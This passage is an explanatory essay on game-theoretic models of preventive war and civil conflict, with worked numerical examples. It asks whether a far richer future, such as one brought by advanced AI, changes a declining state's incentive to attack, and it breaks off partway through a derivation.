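# Does a more valuable future change the case for preventive war?

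## The decision to fight now or wait

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later against a rising rival. The political scientist Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". Leaders of a declining state expect to lose bargaining leverage, face growing demands, and perhaps end up fighting anyway on worse terms. Thucydides attributed Sparta's war against Athens in the fifth century BC to Spartan alarm at the growth of Athenian power. In 1914 German military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia for years to come if it fought alone, but feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together.

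Many declining states have let a rival overtake them. Britain did not fight the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. A shift in power gives leaders a motive for war, but they still have to judge whether war is worth it.

That judgement depends on what there is to win and lose, and advanced AI could make the future far richer than the present. Intuitively, a richer future could make war too costly to start, because there is more to destroy and enough for both sides without fighting. But it could also make dominance too valuable to concede, which gives a state about to fall behind more reason to strike. Both ideas appear in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Citing the engineer Eric Drexler, Rendall and colleagues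 write that growth might remove much of the scarcity that states fight over. But if a state could take over the world by being first to build AI far more capable than people, that prospect alone might set off an intense arms race.

### Prevention and pre-emption

Pre-emption means striking first against an attack that one thinks is imminent. Prevention also involves attacking first, but Levy distinguishes the two by motive. Leaders who pre-empt do not want a war but believe one is about to start, and want the advantage of the first blow. Leaders who choose prevention want a war soon because they expect a later one to go worse.

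*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) compares pre-emption to the position of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other not to do so. Either gunslinger gains by shooting first, whereas in a preventive war only the declining side gains by acting early, and the rising side would much prefer to wait.

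Politicians do not always distinguish "preventive" from "preemptive" war. When Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, senior Israeli politicians called the attack "preemptive". According to DW's *Israel's Iran attack sparks legal debate* (2025), "preventive" was more likely the right word in international law, and US intelligence suggested that Iran was possibly three years away from a bomb. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* likewise finds that the Israeli and American strikes had much more in common with preventive war than with self-defence. The difference matters in law because self-defence requires an imminent attack. It also affects whether leaders consider the size of the future, since those weighing a preventive war are already thinking about the long run, while those who expect an attack the next morning have little time to think about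 the wealth of the next century.

Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. Other scholars also include wars fought to prevent a loss of prestige or a breakdown of international order. The narrow definition suits this question better because it specifies that the declining side fears losing its ability to get a good share later.

### Why war needs an explanation

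Fearon's article shows that expecting to gain from war cannot fully explain why states fight. Suppose two states have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them: half of $100, less the $20. Any split that gives each side more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than war. Both states know this before the war starts, so there must be some other reason they fight.

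In the general version, Fearon represents the thing in dispute as a line from 0 to 1, where state A wants an outcome near 1 and state B wants one near 0. A wins a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs the two sides c_A and c_B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, fighting is worth p − c_A to A, so A will accept any settlement that gives it more than that. B will accept any settlement that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Fearon calls the space between those two points the bargaining range, and it is never empty as long as war costs something.

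Fearon's argument assumes that the states do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize as finely as they like. The second assumption looks doubtful for a throne or a holy city, and Fearon allowed that an indivisible prize might explain some wars. Powell disagrees in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that two states could always draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. If they do not, it is because the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

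A good explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides fail to reach a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Fearon finds two convincing answers. One is that states hide or exaggerate their strength and determination to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. The other is that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping the bargain, as in preventive war.

### What the cost of war is measured against

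Fearon's definition of the costs of war bears directly on whether a richer future matters. He counts the whole prize as 1, so c_A and c_B measure each state's cost of war "relative to any possible benefits", rather than the amount of damage. Two states with little to gain from beating each other would therefore have high costs in this sense, even if neither expected much destruction.

In the $100 example, fighting costs each side $20, or one fifth of the prize. If the prize rises to $1,000 and fighting still costs $20, that share falls to one fiftieth, though the war is as destructive as before. If the cost of fighting also rises, to $200, the share is still one fifth. So to tell whether war has become cheaper relative to the prize, one has to know how much of the new wealth a war would destroy, as well as the size of the prize.

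Powell treats the cost of war as a fraction of the prize, which he values at one in each period. Slantchev (2005) uses a flat sum in dollars in his lecture notes, *Causes of War*. Either assumption is enough to show that a peaceful bargain exists, because that requires only a cost above zero. But as the world gets richer and the prize grows, the cost grows with it under Powell's assumption and stays the same under Slantchev's.

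### The promise that a rising state cannot make

Slantchev also gives the clearest worked example of why preventive war can happen between two sides that understand each other perfectly. State A is declining and state B is rising. They dispute a territory worth $10 billion now and another $10 billion in ten years. A has a 75% chance of winning a war now, but only a 25% chance in ten years. War costs each side $1 billion whenever it happens.

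At the later date, B could expect $6.5 billion from fighting (75% of $10 billion, less $1 billion), so it will not settle for less. The two sides will reach a bargain instead of fighting, but A will get at most $3.5 billion.

If A attacks today and wins, it holds the territory at both dates, so attacking is worth 75% of $20 billion, less $1 billion, or $14 billion. The most B can offer today to prevent an attack is the entire territory, worth $10 billion. Adding the $3.5 billion that A can expect later, peace is worth at most $13.5 billion to A. A therefore attacks, because even B's best offer leaves it half a billion dollars worse off than attacking.

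This leaves both sides worse off. If B could promise to give A an extra $1 billion in ten years, A would get $14.5 billion from peace and would not attack. B would keep $5.5 billion, more than the $4 billion it would get from a war today, so it would gladly make that promise. But both sides know that in ten years B will be strong enough to break the promise, so it is worth nothing today. A rising side cannot bind itself to honour a division it promises now, which is known as the commitment problem.

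A does not expect B to attack. It fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, which Fearon describes as the declining state's fear in general. No one has misjudged the balance of power. Fearon's 1914 example is similar. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to remove a reason for Germany and Austria to attack, but nothing would have held Russia to its word once it had grown stronger.

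Powell argues that peace breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. The rising side can concede enough to dissuade its rival from attacking if the shift is small or slow, but not if it is large and rapid.

Either state can act to make a preventive war less likely. A rising state can limit its own new strength, or let its rival make compensating gains, as European powers sometimes did. A declining state can spend money to slow its decline. Slantchev calculates that if A could hold its later odds at 50% for less than $2 billion, it would do better to pay than to fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the same problem for a United States with a decisive lead in AI, and finds that in the worst case a believable promise not to trample its adversaries would be hard to make, but perhaps feasible.

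Scholars agree less on how much of history this mechanism explains. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy finds the preventive motive in many decisions to go to war but cannot think of a case in which it was sufficient by itself. Fearon's own reading of 1914 is closer to Levy's view. In his account, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and fear of decline made them more willing to risk that it would not. This is reason enough to treat the preventive motive as one cause of war among several.

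### One story and five quantities

To see how a more valuable future affects the declining side's decision, it helps to write its calculation with the value of the future as a separate variable. Fearon and Powell set the value of the prize to one, which suits their purposes but removes that variable.

Suppose two neighbouring states have mines, ports and farmland to divide. Without a war, everything they could divide, now and later, would be worth $1,000 billion. One state is in decline, and its leaders expect that if they do nothing, the rising state will keep demanding new terms until they end up with 40% of the total. If they attack now, they think they have a 70% chance of winning. The war would destroy a fifth of everything, whoever won. The winner would take 80% of what was left, and the loser would keep the rest.

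| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Total value | Everything the two sides could divide, now and later, if there were no war | $1,000 billion |
| s | Peace share | The fraction of V that the declining side expects if it does not attack | 0.4 |
| p | Winning odds | The attacker's probability of winning a war fought now | 0.7 |
| g | Winner's share | The fraction of what survives a war that goes to the winner | 0.8 |
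| d | Destroyed fraction | The fraction of V that war destroys whoever wins | 0.2 |

The leaders can wait and expect $400 billion, or they can fight now. The war would leave $800 billion intact, of which they would get $640 billion if they win and $160 billion if they lose.

The value of s reflects the commitment problem. If the rising state could bind itself to a generous division, s would be higher and the leaders might have no reason to consider war. In Fearon's and Powell's models, s is a result of the bargaining. Here it is taken as given, so the other quantities can be varied one at a time.

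Their models also assume that the winner takes everything, so g equals 1. This is often too high, because g should be lower when victory does not last. Slantchev mentions research showing that defeated countries tend to recover quickly, usually within a generation. Levy similarly points out that if a rival can rebuild in a few years after a limited strike, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk.

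V also depends on how much the leaders care about later years. Levy suggests that elections may make democratic leaders think less far ahead, because they would suffer the political damage from a war themselves but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. A very good twenty-second century adds almost nothing to V for a government that looks only a few years ahead.

### Three meanings of "scaling up"

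A prediction that the future will be ten times richer could mean several different things. Slantchev's disputed territory can illustrate them.

A more valuable future could mean that the payoffs from winning, losing, settling and fighting are all multiplied by the same factor, and nothing else changes. If that factor is ten, the territory is worth $100 billion both now and in ten years, instead of $10 billion, and war costs each side $10 billion instead of $1 billion.

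A more valuable future could instead mean that only the later value is multiplied. The territory is still worth $10 billion today, but in ten years it will be worth $100 billion. This is closer to what people usually have in mind when they talk about AI, since most of the expected wealth does not exist yet. It also shrinks the share of the total that B, the rising state, can offer immediately. In the original example, B could hand over $10 billion of the $20 billion total right away. Now it can hand over only $10 billion of $110 billion, and everything else A might receive depends on what B will agree to later.

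Finally, it could mean multiplying physical resources, such as oil, housing or computing power, without multiplying their value to the people who get them. A tenfold increase in income does not have to make anyone ten times better off. Fearon notes that a state's attitude to risk is always relative to some measure, such as money. A gamble that looks attractive in barrels of oil can look reckless once we consider what the barrels are worth to their owner, because losing the first few may hurt far more than gaining the last few would help. Ten times as much oil may therefore be much less than ten times as strong a reason to fight over it.

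## Why the total cancels when gains and losses are proportional

Attacking is worth $496 billion on average to the leaders of the declining state (70% of $640 billion plus 30% of $160 billion). Waiting is worth $400 billion, so they will attack if they care only about expected wealth.

Suppose the mines, ports and farmland turn out to be worth ten times as much, while the odds and all the fractions stay the same. Attacking is now worth $4,960 billion on average and waiting is worth $4,000 billion. The leaders make the same choice as before, because the destruction from war, the gains from victory and what they can expect from peace have all grown tenfold.

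### Dividing out V

The same thing happens with any other numbers, provided that the side making the choice values wealth linearly, meaning that each extra dollar is worth as much to it as the one before. A war leaves (1 − d)V. The attacker gets the fraction g of that if it wins and 1 − g if it loses. Its average share of what is left is therefore pg + (1 − p)(1 − g), and it does better by attacking if

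(1 − d)[pg + (1 − p)(1 − g)]V > sV.

V multiplies both sides and is greater than zero, so it divides out:

(1 − d)[pg + (1 − p)(1 − g)] > s.

This is the cancellation. The total value determines how much the attacker can expect to get, but not which option gives it more.

Suppose one side has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 30% of everything and give the winner 90% of the rest. On average, that side would get 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, of what is left. Since 70% is left, attacking is worth 0.7 × 0.58, or 40.6% of V. The side should therefore wait if it expects 45% of V from peace, but attack if it expects 35%.

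| | V = 100 | V = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that war destroys | 30 | 30,000 |
| What the attacker has if it wins | 63 | 63,000 |
| What the attacker has if it loses | 7 | 7,000 |
| Expected value of attacking | 40.6 | 40,600 |
| Value of waiting if s = 0.45 | 45 | 45,000 |
| Value of waiting if s = 0.35 | 35 | 35,000 |

Changes in the other quantities can reverse the decision. At a peace share of 0.45, the side would attack if its odds rose from 60% to above about 68%, or if it expected war to destroy less than about 22% of the total. At a peace share of 0.35, it would attack as long as its odds were better than even. These limits are the same whether V is 100 or 100,000, so discovering that the future will be a thousand times richer gives a government no reason to change its decision.

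### Why multiplying everything changes nothing

The total cancels because of a general rule about choice under risk. In expected-utility theory, the standard account of such choices, a person gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number multiplies every average by that number too, so the best option stays the best. Similarly, pricing the ports and farmland in cents instead of dollars would make every figure a hundred times larger but wouldn't change whether war is the better choice.

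Becoming a hundred times richer leaves the decision unchanged only if it brings a hundred times the utility. It does not for people who value each additional dollar less than the last. Growth must also multiply every outcome, including peace, by the same factor.

Both intuitions about a richer future overlook that last condition. Someone who thinks there will be too much to lose is multiplying the destruction but not the gains from victory. Someone who thinks dominance will be too valuable to concede is multiplying the winner's prize but not the loser's share or the value of a peaceful settlement. Either conclusion could still be right, but it needs a reason why one part of the calculation would grow faster than the rest.

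Slantchev's disputed territory shows the same pattern over two dates. If the territory is worth ten times as much at both dates and war costs ten times as much, the value of attacking rises from $14 billion to $140 billion for the declining state. The best peace it can hope for rises in value from $13.5 billion to $135 billion, so it still attacks. The result does not carry over if only the later value grows, because the declining state's share under peace then falls.

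### Countries that fight over each other's wealth

The calculation so far treats everything as one pile to divide. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, instead model two countries that each have wealth to lose. A war costs each country a fraction C of its own wealth, whether it wins or loses. The winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. A country with wealth w that fights a rival with wealth r ends up with (1 − C)w + Gr if it wins and (1 − C − G)w if it loses.

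If its leader has the same interests as the country as a whole, it will want a war when

pGr > [C + (1 − p)G]w.

The left side is the expected gain, which is a country's chance of winning times the amount it would take from its rival. The right side is the expected loss, made up of the certain cost of fighting and the chance of having to give up a fraction G. If both countries become ten times richer, both sides of the inequality become ten times larger, so the size of the wealth again drops out and only the ratio of one country's wealth to the other's remains.

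Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10% of its wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's prewar wealth. Each country can expect to gain 20 and lose 30, so neither wants to fight. In the notation above, V is 200, d is 0.1, and the winner ends up with 130 of the 180 that survives, so g is about 0.72. If each country instead has wealth of 100,000, the expected gain is 20,000 and the expected loss is 30,000, so peace is still better for both.

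Jackson and Morelli also find that only the ratio C/G matters. A war that costs each country 10% and transfers 40% presents the same choice as one that costs 5% and transfers 20%. So a more destructive war can be just as tempting if the weapons or tactics that double the damage also double what the winner can take.

In their model, the odds of winning can depend on how rich the countries are, and they consider three cases. In the first, each country's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined wealth, and a leader whose interests match the country's never wants to start a war. In the second, the odds are even regardless of wealth, and a poor country may want to attack a much richer one. With the costs and gains above, it would attack if its rival were more than one and a half times as rich. In the third, the richer country always wins, so only it has a reason to attack.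 Making both countries ten times richer doesn't change whether either wants to attack in any of these cases, because that depends only on their relative wealth. This reasoning doesn't cover odds that depend on absolute wealth.

Moving wealth from one country to the other, however, can determine whether they go to war. In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100. One has a leader who is eager for war, and it cannot commit to keeping the peace after being paid. A payment of 8 from its neighbour prevents the war, but a payment of 10 does not, because it raises the recipient's chance of winning from about one half to three quarters.

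### Leaders who gain more than they risk

The people who decide on war often have a different share in its gains than in its losses. Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias, B, as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A ruler who owns 2% of the country's wealth but would keep 6% of the spoils has a bias of 3. Bias can also be below 1, for example when an elected politician would lose office after a defeat.

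A biased leader counts the expected gain B times, so the condition for wanting war becomes

BpGr > [C + (1 − p)G]w.

For two equally rich countries with even odds, a leader therefore wants war if B is greater than 1 + 2C/G. When war costs 10% and transfers 40%, the threshold is 1.5. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the expected gain of 20 as 60, which outweighs the expected loss of 30. If both countries have such leaders, they will fight. If only one does, the other country can buy peace for 10, which is also the most its unbiased leader would pay.

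If each side had a thousand times as much wealth, peace would cost 10,000 instead of 10, but the threshold would still be 1.5 and the same rulers would want war. So although bias can explain why a country attacks when its citizens would be better off at peace, it gives no reason to expect more or fewer such attacks as the world gets richer.

That depends on the leader's private rewards growing in proportion to the country's wealth. Jackson and Morelli also count personal recognition and power as sources of bias, and these may not grow in the same way. If a ruler values a place in the history books at a fixed amount, that amount matters less to the decision as the spoils grow. B would then fall as the two countries grew richer, and the ruler's choice would move closer to the one that best serves the country's material interests.

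Two unbiased leaders never go to war in this model if they can make payments to each other and commit to peace afterwards. Jackson and Morelli suggest this as one reason why democracies seldom fight each other. In a preventive war, the rising side cannot make that commitment, so even two leaders who faithfully represent their countries may fight.

### The price of peace when the sides can bargain

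In Powell's one-round example, two states bargain over a territory, and state A holds a fraction q of it. A war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value and give the winner the rest, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A. This is the formula for attacking with g set to 1. A has a reason to fight if p(1 − d) is greater than q.

If A has a 60% chance of winning and war would destroy 30% of the territory's value, war is worth 42% of the territory to A. If A holds only 35%, it would rather fight. But B can offer it 42% and keep 58%, whereas B could expect only 28% from fighting. The difference of 30 percentage points is the share that war would have destroyed, and B gets all of it. In this example B always prefers to make the offer, however much it must concede to bring A up to 42%. The share A must be offered is the same whether the territory is worth a million dollars or a trillion.

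B needs to satisfy A only once here, so there is no commitment problem. In a preventive war, the peace share depends on future bargains, which the total might affect. Powell's repeated version, based on Fearon's model of preventive war, includes these bargains. The states divide a territory in every round, and one of them becomes weaker after the first round. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it attacks when the power shift, multiplied by the fraction that survives a war, is greater than the fraction that war destroys.

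Suppose a declining state's chance of winning a war will fall from 75% to 25%, a power shift of 0.5. The state compares the power shift times the fraction of value that survives war with the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys 20%, it compares 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, with 0.2, and attacks. If war destroys 40%, it compares 0.3 with 0.4 and does not attack. The threshold is one third. Raising the value of every round by the same factor multiplies both sides of this comparison, so the threshold does not change. The total therefore cancels even when the peace share results from bargaining instead of being taken as given, as long as war destroys a fixed fraction of the value.

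### Income and civil war

Economists face the same arithmetic when they try to explain why so many civil wars happen in poor countries. Low wages could explain this, because people who earn little give up little when they leave their work to fight, but a poor country also has less for them to seize. The textbook chapter *Conflict and Development* distinguishes an opportunity-cost effect, by which higher wages discourage fighting, from a prize effect, by which larger spoils encourage it. Economic growth can produce both effects, because it can raise wages and spoils together.

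In their review *Civil War*, Blattman and Miguel (2010) report an argument by Fearon that these effects sometimes cancel. If a government gets all its revenue from taxes on its citizens' incomes, a rise in incomes increases both the wages that rebels give up and the revenue they hope to capture, so the level of income might have no effect on the level of conflict. In the 2009 version of the review, the argument also requires people to be risk-neutral, meaning that they value wealth linearly.

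Imagine a country where a million workers earn $1,000 a year each and pay a tenth of it in tax, so the government collects $100 million. Ten thousand of them consider rebelling. They would give up $10 million in wages over a year of fighting, for a one-in-five chance of capturing a year's revenue. Leaving aside the danger to their lives, the rebels can expect $20 million, twice what they give up. If everyone's income rises to $10,000, they would give up $100 million and could expect $200 million, so the expected gain is still twice the loss.

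According to *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, this "income-neutral" property is typical of models in which rivals divide their resources between producing wealth and seizing it from each other. The paper treats the property as a weakness because civil wars happen overwhelmingly in poor countries and tend to follow economic setbacks. Wars may follow setbacks because people then give up less income by fighting, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) argue in *Economic shocks and civil war*, but this does not explain why poor countries have more wars. The pattern does not refute the arithmetic of cancellation, but it suggests that poor countries differ from rich ones in something besides the total, such as their governments' ability to keep order.

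Oil revenue can upset this balance by raising the gain from rebellion without raising wages. If the government in the example also collects $100 million a year from oil wells, the rebels' expected gain doubles to $40 million, which is four times what they give up instead of twice. In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, Fearon (2005) proposes this as one reason oil exporters seem more prone to civil war, since easy riches make the state a more tempting prize compared with ordinary work. But he also finds signs that oil exporters have weaker institutions than other countries with similar incomes, and he does not claim to know which explanation matters more.

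Blattman and Miguel describe a more general version by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, whose model has two kinds of industry. A boom in an industry that relies mainly on capital raises the risk of conflict, because it makes control of the state more valuable without raising wages. If the industry relies mainly on labour, the boom raises wages and the risk falls. The risk could therefore rise in one country and fall in another even if both grew by the same amount, depending on who receives the new income and how easily someone else could take it.

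### When both sides choose how much to arm

Most of these examples fix the odds of winning in advance. In reality, states can improve their odds by spending more on weapons and soldiers, and a bigger prize gives them more reason to do so. This might make war more ruinous as the stakes rise.

The usual way to model the problem is a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a side that spends $30 against a rival's $20 has a 60% chance. If one side spends x and the other spends y on a prize worth V, the first can expect

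xV/(x + y) − x.

It should keep spending until one more dollar raises the expected prize by one dollar, which happens when yV/(x + y)² = 1. The other side faces the same problem, so both spend the same amount. Substituting x for y gives V/(4x) = 1, so x = V/4.

When the prize is $100, each side spends $25 and has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is $25. Neither side can do better by changing its own spending. If one side spent $20 instead, its chance of winning would fall to 44% and its expected gain to about $24.40. If it spent $30, its chance of winning would rise to 55%, but its expected gain would still fall, to about $24.50.

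Together, the two sides spend half of the prize. If it were worth $100,000, they would spend $25,000 each, which is again half. Neither side would have gained an advantage, even though military spending would have grown a thousandfold and observers might well call it a frantic arms race. The fraction lost now results from both sides' choices instead of being assumed, but it still does not depend on V, because the odds depend only on the ratio between the two efforts.

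The simple contest model leaves out the decision to go to war. Blattman and Miguel point out that arming and fighting are the same thing in such models, so some conflict always takes place. The model can therefore show that the intensity of a struggle is proportional to the prize, but not whether anyone would start one.

*War Over an Internal Prize. Conditions for Peace*, a set of lecture notes based on a model by Beviá and Corchón, adds that decision. Two nations can live in peace with what they have, or fight for everything that both of them own. The loser ends up with nothing. Part of what the two nations spend on the war is lost, and the winner recovers the rest.

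Suppose two nations have wealth of 60 and 40, and 80% of war spending is lost. In a war, each would commit about 31 and could expect to end up with 25, so both do better by keeping the peace. If the split is 90 to 10 instead, the poor nation can commit no more than its 10, and the rich nation needs to commit only about 25 to be the likely winner. The poor nation would have a 28% chance of taking everything that remained. On average that is worth about 20, twice its present wealth, so it prefers war.

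Multiplying both nations' wealth by a thousand would not change either result. In this model, the relative gap between rich and poor makes war attractive. Even with such a gap, a rich nation up to about 33 times as rich as the poor one could buy peace by handing over some of its wealth.

Each nation can spend no more than its own wealth, which grows along with the total. If the limit did not grow, the total would no longer cancel. Suppose that neither side in the simple contest can spend more than $10, perhaps because it has only so many recruits or arms factories. For a prize of $40, the limit makes no difference, since each side would spend $10 anyway, and together they use up half the prize. For a prize of $100, each side would like to spend $25 but can spend only $10, so together they use up a fifth of the prize. For a prize of $1,000, they still spend $20 in total, which is just 2% of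 the prize, and each side can expect to come out $490 ahead.

### What a mistake costs

War can still be likely when the total cancels. In the earlier example, the side with a peace share of 0.35 attacks whether the world is poor or rich, and a ruler with a bias of 3 may want war in both cases. Cancellation means only that growth in V alone gives no one a reason to switch between waiting and attacking.

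The cancellation also doesn't make the decision less important. A side with a peace share of 0.45 that attacks by mistake can expect to lose 4.4% of the total compared with waiting, which is 4.4 when V is 100 and 4,400 when V is 100,000. A side with a peace share of 0.35 that waits by mistake can expect to lose 5.6%. The two sides together lose even more from a war, because it destroys 30% of the total even when attacking is the right choice for the attacker.

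The larger the loss from a mistake, the more worthwhile it is to avoid it. Suppose the leaders think their peace share is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.35. On average they expect 0.40 from waiting, slightly less than the 0.406 they expect from war, so they would attack. If they could find out the true share first, then half the time they would learn that they should wait, which would leave them better off by 4.4% of V than attacking. The information is therefore worth 2.2% of V to them before they learn the answer.

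Suppose finding out costs 5. When V is 100, the information is worth only 2.2, so leaders would attack without investigating. When V is 100,000, the information is worth 2,200, so they would investigate first and then keep the peace half the time. The odds and shares are the same in both cases. The decisions differ because the cost of finding out stays at 5 while the other gains and losses grow with V.

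## Costs that stay fixed while the future grows

A war can destroy only what already exists, such as a port that stands today. If most of the wealth that two states could divide lies in the future, the total may grow while the damage from a war stays about the same. The size of the total then affects the comparison between war and peace, because it cancels out only if the damage grows in proportion to it.

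### The total at which war becomes worth its cost

Suppose a war costs the attacker a fixed amount K, and let a be the share of V that the attacker can expect from fighting before it pays this cost. It does better by attacking if

aV − K > sV.

If a is greater than s, this means

V > K/(a − s).

The side in the earlier example has a 60% chance of winning and would hold 90% of what is left if it won. If war destroys no fixed fraction of the total, V, this side's expected share from fighting is 58%. If it expects 45% of V from peace, fighting would raise its expected share by 13 percentage points. With a fixed war cost of 26, its threshold is 26/0.13, or 200, and it should attack only if V is higher. If it expected 65% from peace, no total would be large enough to make war worthwhile.

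| V | Value of attacking | Value of waiting if s = 0.45 | Value of waiting if s = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 45 | 65 |
| 200 | 90 | 90 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 554 | 450 | 650 |
| 100,000 | 57,974 | 45,000 | 65,000 |

With a peace share of 0.45, fighting offers the larger share, and only the fixed cost, K, deters the attacker. K is 26% of the total, V, when V is 100, but 2.6% when V is 1,000. With a peace share of 0.65, peace offers the larger share, so war remains the worse choice however small K becomes relative to V. Growth therefore strengthens the case for war only where K was what prevented it. Even there, growth changes the decision only once, so a government that would attack when V is 1,000 has no new reason to attack when V is 100,000.

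Most wars would do both kinds of damage. If the war in this example also destroyed 10% of the total, the attacker's expected share would fall to 0.522 and the threshold would rise from 200 to about 361. If it destroyed 20%, the threshold would be about 1,857. If it destroyed more than roughly 22%, the attacker would expect a smaller share from fighting than from peace, and no amount of growth would make the war worthwhile.

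The costs of soldiers' pay, lost equipment and ruined buildings may not grow much with the value of the distant future. A fine that a treaty sets in advance is also fixed, so it could be too small to restrain a power that AI has made dominant. Some damage grows with that value, even though it looks fixed. Suppose a war kills engineers and wrecks power stations, delaying all later income by five years. If the leaders discount later income by 2% a year, they lose about 9% of V, however large V is.

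According to *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, a bigger prize gives more incentive to fight in models where war results from a breakdown in bargaining. The threshold formula supports this when the cost is fixed and the peace share is given. But the rival can usually improve the peace share by making a better offer. When V is 1,000, the attacker expects 554 from war. Its rival could offer 554 and keep 446, which is more than the 420, minus its own costs, that it could expect from war. In a one-off bargain, such an offer always exists, however large the total. A fixed cost leads to war only if something prevents the rival from offering enough. In a preventive war, the obstacle is that the rival would have to deliver much of what it offers later.

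### When most of the wealth comes later

Powell and Slantchev both model this problem. Slantchev's version has only two dates, which makes it easy to increase the later wealth without changing anything else. Wealth is V1 today and V2 at the later date. State A is declining, so its chance of defeating state B falls from pH today to pL at the later date. A war costs A a fixed amount cA and B a fixed amount cB.

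At the later date B could expect (1 − pL)V2 − cB from fighting. The most that A can hope for is what remains, pLV2 + cB. Today B can hand over at most V1. A therefore attacks if

pH(V1 + V2) − cA > V1 + pLV2 + cB.

Collecting the terms in V2 on the left gives

(pH − pL)V2 > (1 − pH)V1 + cA + cB.

The left side is the part of the later value that A loses because its odds of winning fall. The right side is what a settlement can save. With a settlement, A gets all of V1 for certain instead of a chance of winning it, and both sides avoid the costs of war.

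Suppose A's chance of winning a war falls from 70% to 30%, V1 is 1, and war costs each side 0.2. A attacks if 0.4V2 is greater than 0.7, which means V2 is above 1.75.

| V2 | Value of attacking today | Best that A can hope for from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.75 | 1.725 | 1.725 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 70.5 | 31.2 |

Each extra unit of later wealth, V2, adds 0.7 to the value of attacking for A but only 0.3 to the value of peace. B can make up the difference only out of today's wealth, V1, which stays at 1. Once V2 is large enough, even all of V1 is too little to compensate A for what it will lose later.

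For the disputed territory in Slantchev's lecture notes, A attacks if the later value exceeds $9 billion. Slantchev sets it at $10 billion, just enough for A to attack. If it were $100 billion, attacking would be worth $81.5 billion to A, and the best possible peace only $36 billion.

### What the rising side can pay today

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, traces several kinds of conflict to this limit on payments. He reviews a model by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson of a country where a poor majority governs and a rich elite can launch a coup in bad times. The majority wants to prevent the coup by promising the elite low taxes for years to come. But in any one year, it can give the elite no more than that year's output allows. Once normal times return, the elite can no longer threaten a coup, so the majority can raise taxes again. The elite foresees this and launches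 the coup while times are bad.

A rebel group facing a temporarily weak government is in a similar position. Even complete control of the region for one year may be worth less to the rebels than a chance of permanent secession, and the government may take back any further concessions when it recovers.

A rising state might get around the limit by borrowing against its future. In the example where V2 is 5, A needs another 1.3 to give up attacking. If B could borrow 1.3 from a third country and repay it later without interest, B would end up with 2.0, compared with the 1.6 it could expect from a war today. Both A and B would then do at least as well as by fighting. A could not be the lender, because B might refuse to repay it once B was stronger. The third country would need some hold over B that A lacks, such as control of markets that B will still want to use.

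If there is no such lender and the cost of war is fixed, any fall in A's odds leads A to attack when V2 is large enough. For example, if A's odds fall only from 70% to 69% and the other numbers stay the same, A attacks once V2 passes 70. A smaller fall would raise that threshold.

### Costs that grow with the later prize

That conclusion depends on the costs staying at 0.2 each while V2 rises to 70 and beyond. Suppose instead that a war costs each side a fraction k of whatever is at stake. A war today puts V1 + V2 at stake, while a war at the later date puts only V2 at stake. Replacing the fixed costs with these amounts, A attacks if

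(pH − pL − 2k)V2 > (1 − pH + k)V1.

Making both dates ten times richer changes nothing, because it multiplies both sides of the inequality by ten. Growth that comes only later does matter, because it raises V2 relative to V1. If the odds of winning fall from 70% to 30%, war starts once V2 is more than twice V1 when k is 10%, or more than four and a half times V1 when k is 15%.

As V2 keeps growing, the term in V1 becomes negligible. All that remains is whether

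pH − pL > 2k,

and the size of the future has dropped out again. A fall of 40 percentage points in the odds leads to war if a war would cost each side less than 20% of what is at stake. If it would cost each side 25%, A keeps the peace however rich the later period is. So does a state whose odds fall from 70% to 69%, if a war would cost each side even 1%.

The timing of growth and the type of cost therefore have separate effects. Wealth that arrives late makes a preventive war harder to avert with concessions, even when costs are proportional, but only up to a limit that depends on the power shift and the cost of war. Fixed costs remove that limit. A government that expects its rival to overtake it slowly has little to fear from a rich future if costs are proportional, but may come to see war as worthwhile if they are fixed.

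### Slumps and lasting poverty

The difference between the level of wealth and its timing also matters in civil wars. This difference is why Chassang and Padró i Miquel can explain wars that follow economic setbacks, but not why poor countries have more wars.

Blattman and Miguel set out the condition behind this result. Suppose two groups each produce θ in a year of peace. A group that attacks wins with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of that year's output. Let W be the value, from next year on, of having won, and Q the value of continued peace. If δ is the weight that the group gives to next year compared with this year, it keeps the peace if

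θ[1 − 2p(1 − d)] ≥ δ(pW − Q).

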